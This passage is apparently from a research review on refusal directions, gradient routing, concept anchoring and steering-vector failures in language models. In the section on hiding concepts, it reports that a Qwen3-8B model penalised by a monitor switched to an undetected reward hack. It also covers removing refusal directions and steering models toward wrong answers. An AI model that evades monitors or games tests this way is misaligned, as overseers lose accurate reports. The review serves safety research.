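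*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) suggests that a refusal direction can mainly control how a reply begins. It covers a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer because it lacks the information. Kazei used different methods to find three candidate directions in Qwen3-1.7B, which were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Steering along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals, usually with the word "As". Only about a third of these replies became real refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening word without steering produced real refusals at the same rate.

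This fits the idea that opening words shape the direction, although Kazei didn't test how training produced the direction. It also shows that one direction can be enough to start a refusal even when others can too. In a second model, Gemma 2 2B, strong steering led to complete refusals in 87% of cases, so in that model the direction controls more than the opening.

### Latent adversarial training

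Latent adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, but it alters activations inside the model rather than the input. For each example, an optimizer looks for the change δ, up to a fixed size, to the activation h that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at h + δ.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected such disturbances to scatter the representation of refusal. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, a version trained with altered input embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens), and a version trained with altered activations at the fourth layer. In each version they subtracted the activations for 100 harmless requests from those for 100 harmful ones, and measured how much of the variance in the differences each direction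 explained:

| Version | First direction | Second direction | Together | 1 / first share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% | 2.0 |
| Altered embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% | 2.3 |
| Altered activations | 54% | 20% | 74% | 1.9 |

Training with altered activations concentrated the differences. Most of the change is in the second direction, whose share roughly quadrupled. The last column approximates the stable rank by treating the variance as total squared length. By that measure, the latent-trained model is hardly more concentrated than the chat model, because stable rank depends only on the leading direction's share. Two reasonable measures of dimension can therefore give different estimates of how much training changed.

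Abbas and colleagues then removed one refusal direction from each version and tested it on 520 harmful requests. They used directions from the model itself and from other versions. The table shows the share of requests that each model still refused:

| Source of the direction | Chat model | Altered embeddings | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| Chat model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
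| Latent-trained model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

The researchers conclude that latent adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The comparison with the chat model doesn't establish this, since the 95% intervals around 16.9% and 20.4% overlap. The embedding-trained model kept clearly more refusals (38.1%) than the latent-trained model when each lost its own direction, but it lost many more when the researchers used a direction from either of the other models. Its own direction was less effective, so the 38.1% overstates the model's robustness.

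When the same direction was removed from each model, the latent-trained model kept the most refusals in both cases, although some gaps are within the margin of error. Its own direction was also the most effective on the other two models. A plausible explanation is that latent adversarial training made the refusal direction easier to estimate accurately without making the model's refusals easier to remove. The results come from a single 7-billion-parameter base model, and the team removed only one direction at a time, even though the second direction had grown most.

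### Low dimension, few components and no backups

A behaviour can occupy few directions, depend on few components or lack backups, and none of these properties implies another. Suppose that a behaviour's strength is the sum of what several heads write into the residual stream, and that removing a direction removes it from every activation. The last two columns show how much of the behaviour survives:

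| Arrangement | Directions used in the intact model | One direction removed | One active head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head writes along one direction | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Ten heads write equally along one direction | 1 | 0% | 90% |
| One head writes equally along ten directions | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| One head, with a dormant backup on the same direction | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| One head, with a dormant backup on another direction | 1 | 100% | 100% |

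In four of these arrangements, the intact model uses a single direction and the stable rank is 1. Even so, removing that direction may eliminate the behaviour or leave it untouched, and the same is true of removing a head. A concept's dimension in the intact model therefore doesn't show which ablations will work.

Few studies measure more than one or two of these properties. Haskins and Adams measured dependence on single components but not the number of directions. Labunets and Abbas and colleagues measured directions but not which components write them. None of the three removed the main site and then searched the rest of the model for a replacement.

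The number of directions also depends on which refusals researchers include. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The leading direction explains more of the variance in refusals of harmful requests, and it takes substantially more directions to explain 80% of the variance in mistaken refusals.

Many components can write along the same refusal direction, as in the table's second row. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) chose one refusal direction in each of four models and looked for the earlier attention and MLP layers that produce it. They needed 10 to 13 of these layers, or 28% to 48% of those available, to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream. Their search may not have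 found the smallest possible set. Even so, refusal could be one-dimensional in these models without depending on one component.

Siu and colleagues also removed the direction only from the layers outside the selected set. This had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, but the effect was noticeable in Mistral Small 3.2 (17.8%) and Qwen3-4B (34.6%). They suggest that these last two models encode refusal more redundantly.

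The figures fit layers that all contribute to one total better than layers that back each other up. If the excluded layers could replace the selected ones, intervening on the selected layers alone should have left most refusals intact. Instead, it had 91% of the full effect in Qwen and all of it in Mistral. Refusal in these models is spread over many layers, but the excluded layers didn't act as an effective backup. The study didn't test whether later layers or another direction could provide one.

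The training objective can also change how many components carry refusal, but its effect depends on the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers; supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about safety before each answer; and ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two methods used the same prompts, while ORPO needed a different, smaller dataset.

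In Llama, supervised fine-tuning produced a circuit in which a single late attention head had the strongest effect and worked against refusal. The head's effect was −0.33 with supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 with added reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects in favour of refusal under both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, ranging from 0.24 to 0.47 across the two methods. Adding reasoning made Gemma's circuit more uneven, with a few MLP layers dominating. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated under all three methods.

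Supervised fine-tuning therefore concentrated the effect in one model and spread it widely in another. Gemma's developers trained it by distillation, and the researchers suggest this may be why the refusal directions from the three methods become more alike again in its middle layers. They didn't test this, and they don't offer it as a reason for the spread across components.

Steering a single attention head in the fine-tuned Gemma model did little to increase its refusals of harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the Hydra effect, but they didn't measure whether other components compensated. If many heads contribute about equally to refusal, steering one would have little effect even if none of the others changed.

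## Can training put a concept at a chosen site, and does removal then work?

Training can put a concept at a chosen site, and removing that site can then eliminate most of the targeted ability or behaviour. Gradient routing, which controls which weights learn from which examples, has achieved this in language models of up to 32 billion parameters. Sparse concept anchoring, which pulls a concept toward a chosen direction, has worked only in a tiny network that reproduces colours. A third method, training with very few nonzero weights, doesn't let developers choose the site, but it makes circuits small enough to find and remove.

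### Gradient routing

A model normally learns by backpropagation, which works backward from the loss and computes a gradient for every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying some of those gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. If a component produces the activation a, they pass on

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum equals a whatever m is, so the model's prediction doesn't change. With m = 1 the component learns from the example as usual, and with m = 0 it learns nothing.

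Suppose a model's score for virology terms is u + v, where u is an ordinary weight and v is a weight reserved for virology. Both start at 0, and the right score is 1. On texts labelled as virology, the mask lets only v learn. The table shows where small, equal training steps lead:

| Training | u | v | Score after removing v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing, all virology texts labelled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
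| Routing, half of them labelled | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Discarding the labelled half, no reserved weight | 1 | – | 1 |

In the third row, v learns from every virology text and u from only half of them. The faster v grows, the less error remains for u to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it is the main reason to prefer routing to data filtering. Filtering discards the labelled texts, but the whole model still learns from any virology texts that were not labelled.

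Researchers first tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added neurons, routed the learning from stories about forests and trees to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did, which leaves the labeled stories out of training. The advantage remained after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this harm grew with the amount of data routed.

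The side effects of removal were more obvious in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous-biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94. After 32 steps of repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology texts, the remaining increases were 0.18 on biology texts and 0.03 on web text, so the removal was selective only after the repair. It affected more than the 20 routed tokens, since the biology loss was still 0.17 higher when the researchers excluded those tokens from the calculation.

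In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by masking the gradients of the weights themselves, which leaves the rest of backpropagation intact. They also switched off the reserved part while training on some of the text labelled as off-topic, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After ablation, the model was worse at biology than models that had the same general performance but were trained on filtered data. Reaching that general performance took about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training.

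The model was also slow to relearn biology. It needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an ordinary model's performance on the subject, as many as a model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects. A model whose representations of biology had been corrupted after training needed only 50. The routed model's slow relearning may be partly due to its slightly weaker general performance. Late in fine-tuning, it recovered at about the same rate as an equally weak model trained without the articles labelled as biology.

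Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved site by training a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After ablation, the model handled Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

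Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch off any combination of these modules. The team measured performance on a topic as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With half the labels missing, the model scored 0.60 on topics whose modules were off, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The model still had considerable ability on those topics, partly because general language skill helps with every topic.

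With complete labels, the modular models closely matched models trained on filtered data at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal was more thorough in larger models. Training one modular model for five combinations of topics took a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. The separation was deliberately incomplete, with half of the batches on a special topic also updating the shared weights, because this made the model better at the topic when its module was on.

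Routing can also confine a behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' coding work. Half the records contained reward hacks, which are solutions that pass a test while defeating its purpose, and only a fifth of these hacks were labelled. After ablation, the model hacked none of 99 new tasks, even when a prompt told it to. Under the same prompt, the model before fine-tuning and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30% of the tasks. Ablation therefore removed more than the fine-tuning had taught. Ward and colleagues note that this can be a drawback, since the model was ignoring an instruction. Without the prompt, most methods produced few hacks. Each result comes from a single training run.

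### Sparse concept anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, shape activations directly by adding terms to the loss. They tested the idea on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input was a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue. In the first version, the network compressed it to four numbers and rescaled them into a vector z of length 1. The loss was

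reconstruction error + λ₁ × crowding + λ₂ × (1 − v·z)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the added terms. Crowding is the average of (z_i·z_j)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of samples. It is 0.37 for two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.99 but only 0.00003 at 0.9, so it pushes apart only activations that nearly coincide.

The last term, the anchor, applies only to samples labelled red, and v is the chosen direction (1, 0, 0, 0). The term is 0.4 for an activation of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and zero for one that lies exactly on v. About 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) were labelled red, and the labels were deliberately noisy. In some runs, including the one described next, a similar term also drew about 108 labelled vivid colours toward the first two dimensions, which arranged the hues in a wheel.

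A single anchor was enough for suppression, which removes the activation's component along v while the network runs. For pure red, this leaves almost none of the activation, so the network should output something like middle gray. The mean squared error would then be (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3, or 0.25, and the measured error was 0.28. Lime, purple and cyan didn't change. The removed component is proportional to a colour's cosine similarity to red, so the error should grow with the square of that similarity. This prediction fit the measured errors with an R² of 0.99.

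Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red permanently by zeroing the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. The error for red rose by 0.33, but the error for cyan rose by 0.34, and R² fell to 0.37. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had been free to represent it at the negative end of the same axis. The suppression formula would remove a negative component too, but the published plots show cyan's end of the axis still occupied after suppression, so the suppression seems to have acted only on the positive end.

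A second version reserved the dimension for red by adding two penalties that apply to every sample, labelled or not. One is the square of the activation's first entry, which penalizes any use of the red dimension. The other penalizes activations that point toward a chosen direction, which in the published plots is the end of the axis opposite red. The penalties dominated early in training and cleared the dimension. The anchor then became stronger and drew red into it. Zeroing the weights now raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for every other tested colour, including cyan, unchanged. R² was 0.98.

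That figure comes from one network, which Fraser and Wielopolski chose for its selectivity from the 60 they trained. Ablation was less consistent across all 60, with an average R² of 0.86 and a spread of 0.15, compared with 0.95 and 0.02 for the earlier suppression with a single anchor. The second version also had five dimensions instead of four and different hidden layers, so the penalties weren't the only change.

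The failure with cyan shows that a known site is not yet an exclusive site. A site can fail to be exclusive in two ways, and each spoils a different part of an ablation:

| | No other concept uses the site | Other concepts use it too |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is nowhere else | Complete and selective | Complete, but harms other concepts |
| The concept is elsewhere too | Selective, but incomplete | Incomplete and harmful |

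Red falls in the top right cell with the single anchor, and in the top left once the extra penalties are added. The Spanish that leaked out of its reserved weights is a mild case of the bottom row, and a full backup would be a severe one.

The autoencoder makes the top row unusually easy to reach. Every colour has to pass through one short vector of length 1, and if red sits exactly at (1, 0, 0, 0), the other entries are zero and can't hold a second copy. A transformer has no such bottleneck. The residual stream can carry a concept past the anchored layer, and attention can copy it from another token. Even at the anchored layer, a unit-length activation with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the anchor has a perpendicular component of length 0.31, which could hold another copy. Nobody has tested anchoring in a transformer, so the colour result is weak evidence about whether it would prevent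 backups there.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. The models started dense and grew sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

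Developers don't decide where a model stores a concept, so they have to look for it. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote to close a string that opened with a double quote. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or one block's read from or write to a single entry of the residual stream). The training turned off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low. They replaced the activation of each node that was off with its mean, which is called mean ablation.

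The remaining nodes are sufficient for the task by construction. To test whether they are also necessary, the team ablated them and left the rest of the model intact. Performance fell severely, so no strong backup took over.

The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same general performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer marks the position and type of the opening quote, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies the type to the end of the string.

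Even this small circuit isn't an exclusive site, because it uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. Ablating those components could harm whatever uses the other 32. The necessity test measured damage to the task itself, so it doesn't show how selective the removal would be.

Redundancy also remained despite the constraint. One circuit counts open brackets to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Attention layer 2 writes the count to one entry of the residual stream, and layer 3 writes a nearly identical signal to the same entry. One head in layer 3 performs essentially the same computation as layer 2. Zeroing layer 3's signal raised the model's loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007.

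Gao and colleagues then removed layer 3 from their description of the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate, so the published circuit is simpler than the one in the model. They didn't test whether layer 3 could take over if layer 2 were missing.

The pruned circuits may also misrepresent how the model works. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test that uses resample ablation instead of mean ablation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicated their main results but presented evidence that the circuits differ from the models' actual computations.

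Sparse models sacrifice far more capability than gradient routing does. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. A second such edit had a weaker effect.

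### Could such training teach a model to hide a concept?

If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds a certain concept in its activations, training can lower the penalty by removing the concept or by changing its representation so that the detector misses it. The second outcome would create a route that nobody knows about, which is worse for oversight than an ordinary backup. Critics of anchoring therefore object to any use of a model's internal structure in training.

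Fraser and Wielopolski's later summary of their work, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), argues that the loss never penalizes the network for representing red. The loss only favours one place for the representation, and suppression or ablation happens after training. Training therefore doesn't reward hiding the concept.

This answer is good for the single anchor but weaker for the version that made ablation work. In that version, the extra penalties also apply to red samples, and early in training they penalize representing red in the reserved dimension more than representing it elsewhere. This pushes red away from the site that developers will later inspect, though it doesn't penalize the concept itself. In the colour network, the anchor evidently overcame this pressure by the end of training, since ablation removed red. A large model would have many more places where an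 early copy could form, and no later loss term would require that copy to be deleted.

The best related evidence comes from Ward and colleagues, who compared two uses of the same imperfect monitor during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return each solution with a test program, which it could tamper with. The monitor caught only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When flagged answers lost reward, the model stopped cheating that way but deleted the check that each number appears only once in about 26% of its answers. The monitor missed this, so a developer relying on it would have thought the model was honest.

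With gradient routing, flagged answers kept their full reward but updated only an added set of neurons. The model cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of its answers, and the other kinds of cheating didn't grow. Removing the added neurons cut total cheating to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. Without routing, the same setup left cheating at about 22%.

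This supports the idea behind the anchoring reply, which is that a signal that decides where a model learns something creates less pressure to evade detection than one that lowers its reward. But the monitor used the model's answers, not its activations, and the researchers chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire. Training also put little pressure on the model to find other ways to cheat while the easy one still earned reward.

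That last feature can make routing fail. In one version of a sorting task, a small model attempted the cheat on every prompt, so it produced no honest answers to learn from. Penalties worked slightly better in that version. Ward and colleagues also warn that routing won't remove undetected cheating if that cheating doesn't depend on the neurons that learn the detected kind.

Testing the anchoring reply would require a transformer and labels that consistently miss one kind of example. In the colour experiment, a random subset of red samples received labels, so the network couldn't learn to treat unlabelled reds differently. Researchers could instead label a concept only when it appears in English, for instance. They would then train three otherwise identical models: one without intervention, one with an anchor, and one with a penalty on the concept. After removing the anchored site, they would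 refit probes and look for components that take over.

If the concept turned up elsewhere more often in the anchored model than in the untreated one, the reply would be wrong. If this happened only in the penalized model, the result would support the reply. The researchers should then repeat the test after reinforcement learning in which a monitor at the anchored site affects reward, because that would restore the incentive to encode the concept elsewhere.

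### Comparing the methods on reliability

The four requirements for a reliable intervention give a mixed picture:

| Requirement | Gradient routing | Sparse concept anchoring | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Close to never having trained on the topic | Yes, for red | Ablating the circuit severely harms the task |
| Selective | Small cost in later versions, large in early ones | For ablation, only with a reserved dimension | Unknown, and nodes have other connections |
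| Predictable with strength | Yes, in one test | Not tested at partial strength | Two preliminary examples |
| Durable | Resists limited retraining | Untested | Untested |

Gradient routing has the strongest evidence of complete removal in language models. The researchers measured performance after ablation, so the results include anything a backup restored. Gradient routing also has the only direct evidence on the effect of module strength. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased a module's strength from zero to full, performance on its topic returned to the level of an ordinary model while general performance stayed the same.

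Routing can also create a site for steering. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients pass through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a single number to that entry made the model write about California. "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also aligned with the entry, although only "California" had been routed. The experiment didn't test removal, so it established that the concept was present at that entry but not that it was absent elsewhere.

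To test durability, Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens per removed topic. They expect a determined adversary with more data to recover some of the ability, even from a model trained on filtered text.

With anchoring, the ablation itself might leave a clue to what was removed. Suppose the colour network produces (5, 0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) for red before rescaling. Zeroing the first entry leaves a vector of length 0.05, which rescaling turns into (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), an arbitrary colour. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that anyone who can read the activations before rescaling could notice the unusually short vectors and work out which inputs produced them. It is unknown whether that would help someone restore the concept.

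Later training could also undo the separation even if no one is trying to. Roland and colleagues applied routing only during pretraining and don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve it. If developers run those stages with every module switched on and no masks, the shared weights can start to learn what had been confined to the modules.

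## Why do steering vectors fail, and is redundancy the cause?

The best-supported explanation for why steering vectors fail is that a single vector often represents the target behaviour badly, so adding it moves some activations the wrong way. Steering can also fail because the model recovers while generating text, or because later training restores the old behaviour. Redundancy probably isn't the main cause. Backup circuits could contribute to any of these failures, but none of the main studies looked for them.

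Redundancy also predicts failure for only some uses of steering. In an OR gate, suppressing one route leaves the behaviour intact, but activating one route is enough to produce it. Redundancy should therefore make a behaviour harder to suppress and, if anything, easier to induce, yet attempts to induce a behaviour often fail too.

### When one vector fits badly

A common way to make a steering vector is contrastive activation addition. The experimenter collects pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that shows the behaviour and the other ending in the opposite answer. The experimenter then subtracts the second prompt's activation from the first's and averages the results over all pairs to get the steering vector.

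*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this method on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets of two-choice questions about personality and conduct. On average, steering increased the logit difference between the answer that showed the behaviour and the other answer, but it reduced this difference on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

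Redundancy does not easily explain reversals. A backup that compensates for steering should shrink the steering effect toward zero, and it would have to overcompensate to reverse it. Rushing and Nanda did see self-repair overcompensate on some tokens, but a vector that points in the wrong direction is a simpler explanation. Recovery over many tokens can't be the cause, because Braun measured only the logits for the next token.

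Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours were easy to steer. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences that went into it. A small example shows why it matters:

| Differences from two pairs | Steering vector | Average cosine similarity | Average length of differences / length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 1.1 |
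| (1, 2) and (1, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 2.2 |

All four differences have the same length, but those in the second row mostly cancel, so the resulting vector is short and matches neither pair well. The ratio in the last column was around 2 in Braun's most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable.

The second measure is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Project every activation onto the vector and compute

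d′ = |difference between the two group means| / √(average of the two group variances)

If the group means are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, but 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. In the second case the groups overlap heavily, so an activation's position along the vector predicts the behaviour poorly.

Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The link with effect size may be partly due to vector length. Braun added the vectors at their natural length, so when the differences cancel, the vector is shorter and the same multiplier changes the activations less. A shorter vector would not by itself cause more reversals, though.

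Better training prompts didn't make steering reliable. Braun compared seven kinds, some of which included an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or both. These additions should have helped if the original prompts had failed to evoke the behaviour, but steering still moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt, and no kind was clearly best. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet mostly the same datasets were easy or hard to steer. Braun concludes that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the behaviour, which a constant shift can't always capture.

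The prompt experiment also weakens the case that agreement makes steering reliable. Instructions and examples made the differences agree more but did not make steering more reliable. Using the same instruction in every prompt may add the same component to every difference, even if that component is unrelated to the behaviour. All the test questions used the original format, which may have put the other prompts at a disadvantage.

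### A bad line or a bad estimate?

A steering vector can fit badly because no single direction represents the behaviour, or because a good direction exists but the experimenter estimated it badly. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) offer evidence on which is the case. They tested six newer models on 38 datasets and computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, or 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

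A test of what the ratio detects used artificial activations built from one known behaviour direction and many noise directions. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the steering vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), weakly with the number of active noise directions (−0.33), and not at all with how much the directions overlapped.

In this artificial test the behaviour lies exactly on a line, so a low ratio can come from a bad estimate alone. More data would correct random error but not systematic error. For example, if the answers showing a behaviour are also more polite, the average difference includes politeness, however many pairs the experimenter collects. Braun's vectors had mostly stabilized by 150 pairs, so random error was not the main problem there. The evidence from real models is only correlational, and both studies used multiple-choice questions.

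Other 2026 papers propose different shapes for the representation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) keeps concepts linear but attributes unstable steering to structure that varies between samples. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies concepts that lie on a curve and finds that following the curve moves the output smoothly from one state to another. Crowding may also matter, since directions with close neighbours tended to be less steerable in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). If the problem is a poor estimate of the direction, cleaner training pairs should help a straight vector. If the representation is curved, they shouldn't help much, but following the curve should.

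### The wrong layer

A good vector can also look useless if the experimenter adds it at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's unembedding matrix to activations at each layer and counted how often the right answer ranked first. The best layer's score predicted the largest steering effect across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

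For factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero through layer 15 of 26. Steering worked at late layers but did almost nothing at the middle layer. An experimenter who tried only the middle layer, a common choice, would have wrongly concluded that these concepts couldn't be steered. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also finds that the best layer depends heavily on the concept.

Billa also argues that middle layers already contain the concepts in a nonlinear form, because a small trained network could extract the answers from them. This evidence is less convincing. On geography questions, the trained network reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, although the model answered only 60% correctly, so the network may have learned some answers itself instead of reading them from the model.

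### Recovery while the model writes

McKenzie and colleagues tested active recovery directly in their study of Llama-3.3-70B's mid-response corrections, an effect they call endogenous steering resistance. They took their steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a large set of features, each with its own direction. Only a few features are active at once.

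The team paired 38 everyday requests, such as how to organize a closet, with features for unrelated concrete topics. They added the feature's direction at one layer for every generated token, at a strength that lowered the average first-attempt score to about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the responses and counted a new attempt only when the text explicitly started over.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. The last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of these, which gives the 3.8% recovery rate. The four smaller models started over in at most 1.2% of steered responses, and no model started over in any of the 7,892 unsteered responses. The experiment included only one large model, so the difference could come from size, architecture or training. Directions taken from Wikipedia articles produced a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the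 effect isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

To find features involved in recovery, the team shuffled ordinary responses among the requests and looked for features that distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones. Zeroing the 26 features they found reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity caused no reduction.

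Removing the 26 features left three quarters of the repeated attempts, so they are not a complete recovery circuit. Roughly half of them were no more active on off-topic text than on on-topic text, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new requests, removing all 26 cut repeated attempts from 23 to 14 and recoveries from 12 to 9, with about 240 responses per condition. These counts are too small to measure the effect precisely.

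Steering continued to interfere after the model tried to correct itself. When an unsteered model was given an off-topic opening and tried to correct itself, it succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. On-topic text already written explains only about half of the improvement after a restart, and McKenzie and colleagues can't yet tell whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism.

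Fine-tuning made recovery more frequent but no more effective. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial responses that drift off topic, admit the mistake and then answer the question. They trained only on the text from the admission onward, so that the model wouldn't learn to drift. The recovery rate rose from 0.4% to 18.3% because the model started over more often, while the share of new attempts that improved on the first stayed the same. The model wasn't steered during training, and doing so might teach it to recover better. Similarly, instructing the 70-billion-parameter model to stop and get back on track raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

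The experiments used only harmless distractions, so they don't show whether recovery would protect a model from hostile steering or block steering meant to make it safer. Explicit recovery also explains few steering failures, because even Llama-3.3-70B recovered this way in only 4% of its steered responses. Silent recovery may be more common. The team tried to measure it with a second automatic judge but gave up because the judge flagged recovery in many responses where a human found little.

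### Does noticing steering help a model resist it?

Fine-tuning can teach models to detect steering, but so far it has made them easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report whether a concept's vector had been added to their activations and, if so, which concept it was. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model reported steering when there was none.

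The detector responds to particular directions rather than to disturbances in general. Gemma 2 9B usually detected vectors similar to those used in training, but almost never detected vectors of the same length produced by a different method, such as principal component analysis.

To test resistance, the researchers steered five of the models toward a specific wrong answer on 150 factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often after detection training. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B, where the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

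Detection training also damaged the models. Gemma's accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. So it is unclear how much of the extra susceptibility comes from learning to detect steering and how much from the side effects of fine-tuning.

In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually turned the vectors for different concepts toward one shared direction, which led the model to report steering. Detecting the steering didn't help the model resist it, plausibly because the training didn't reward the model for using this signal to cancel the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest rewarding correct answers under steering instead. Removing small groups of attention heads hardly affected detection, so the mechanism may be spread out, or other heads may have compensated.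 Detection without resistance could still matter if a model behaved differently when it noticed that evaluators were steering it.

### When later training restores the behaviour

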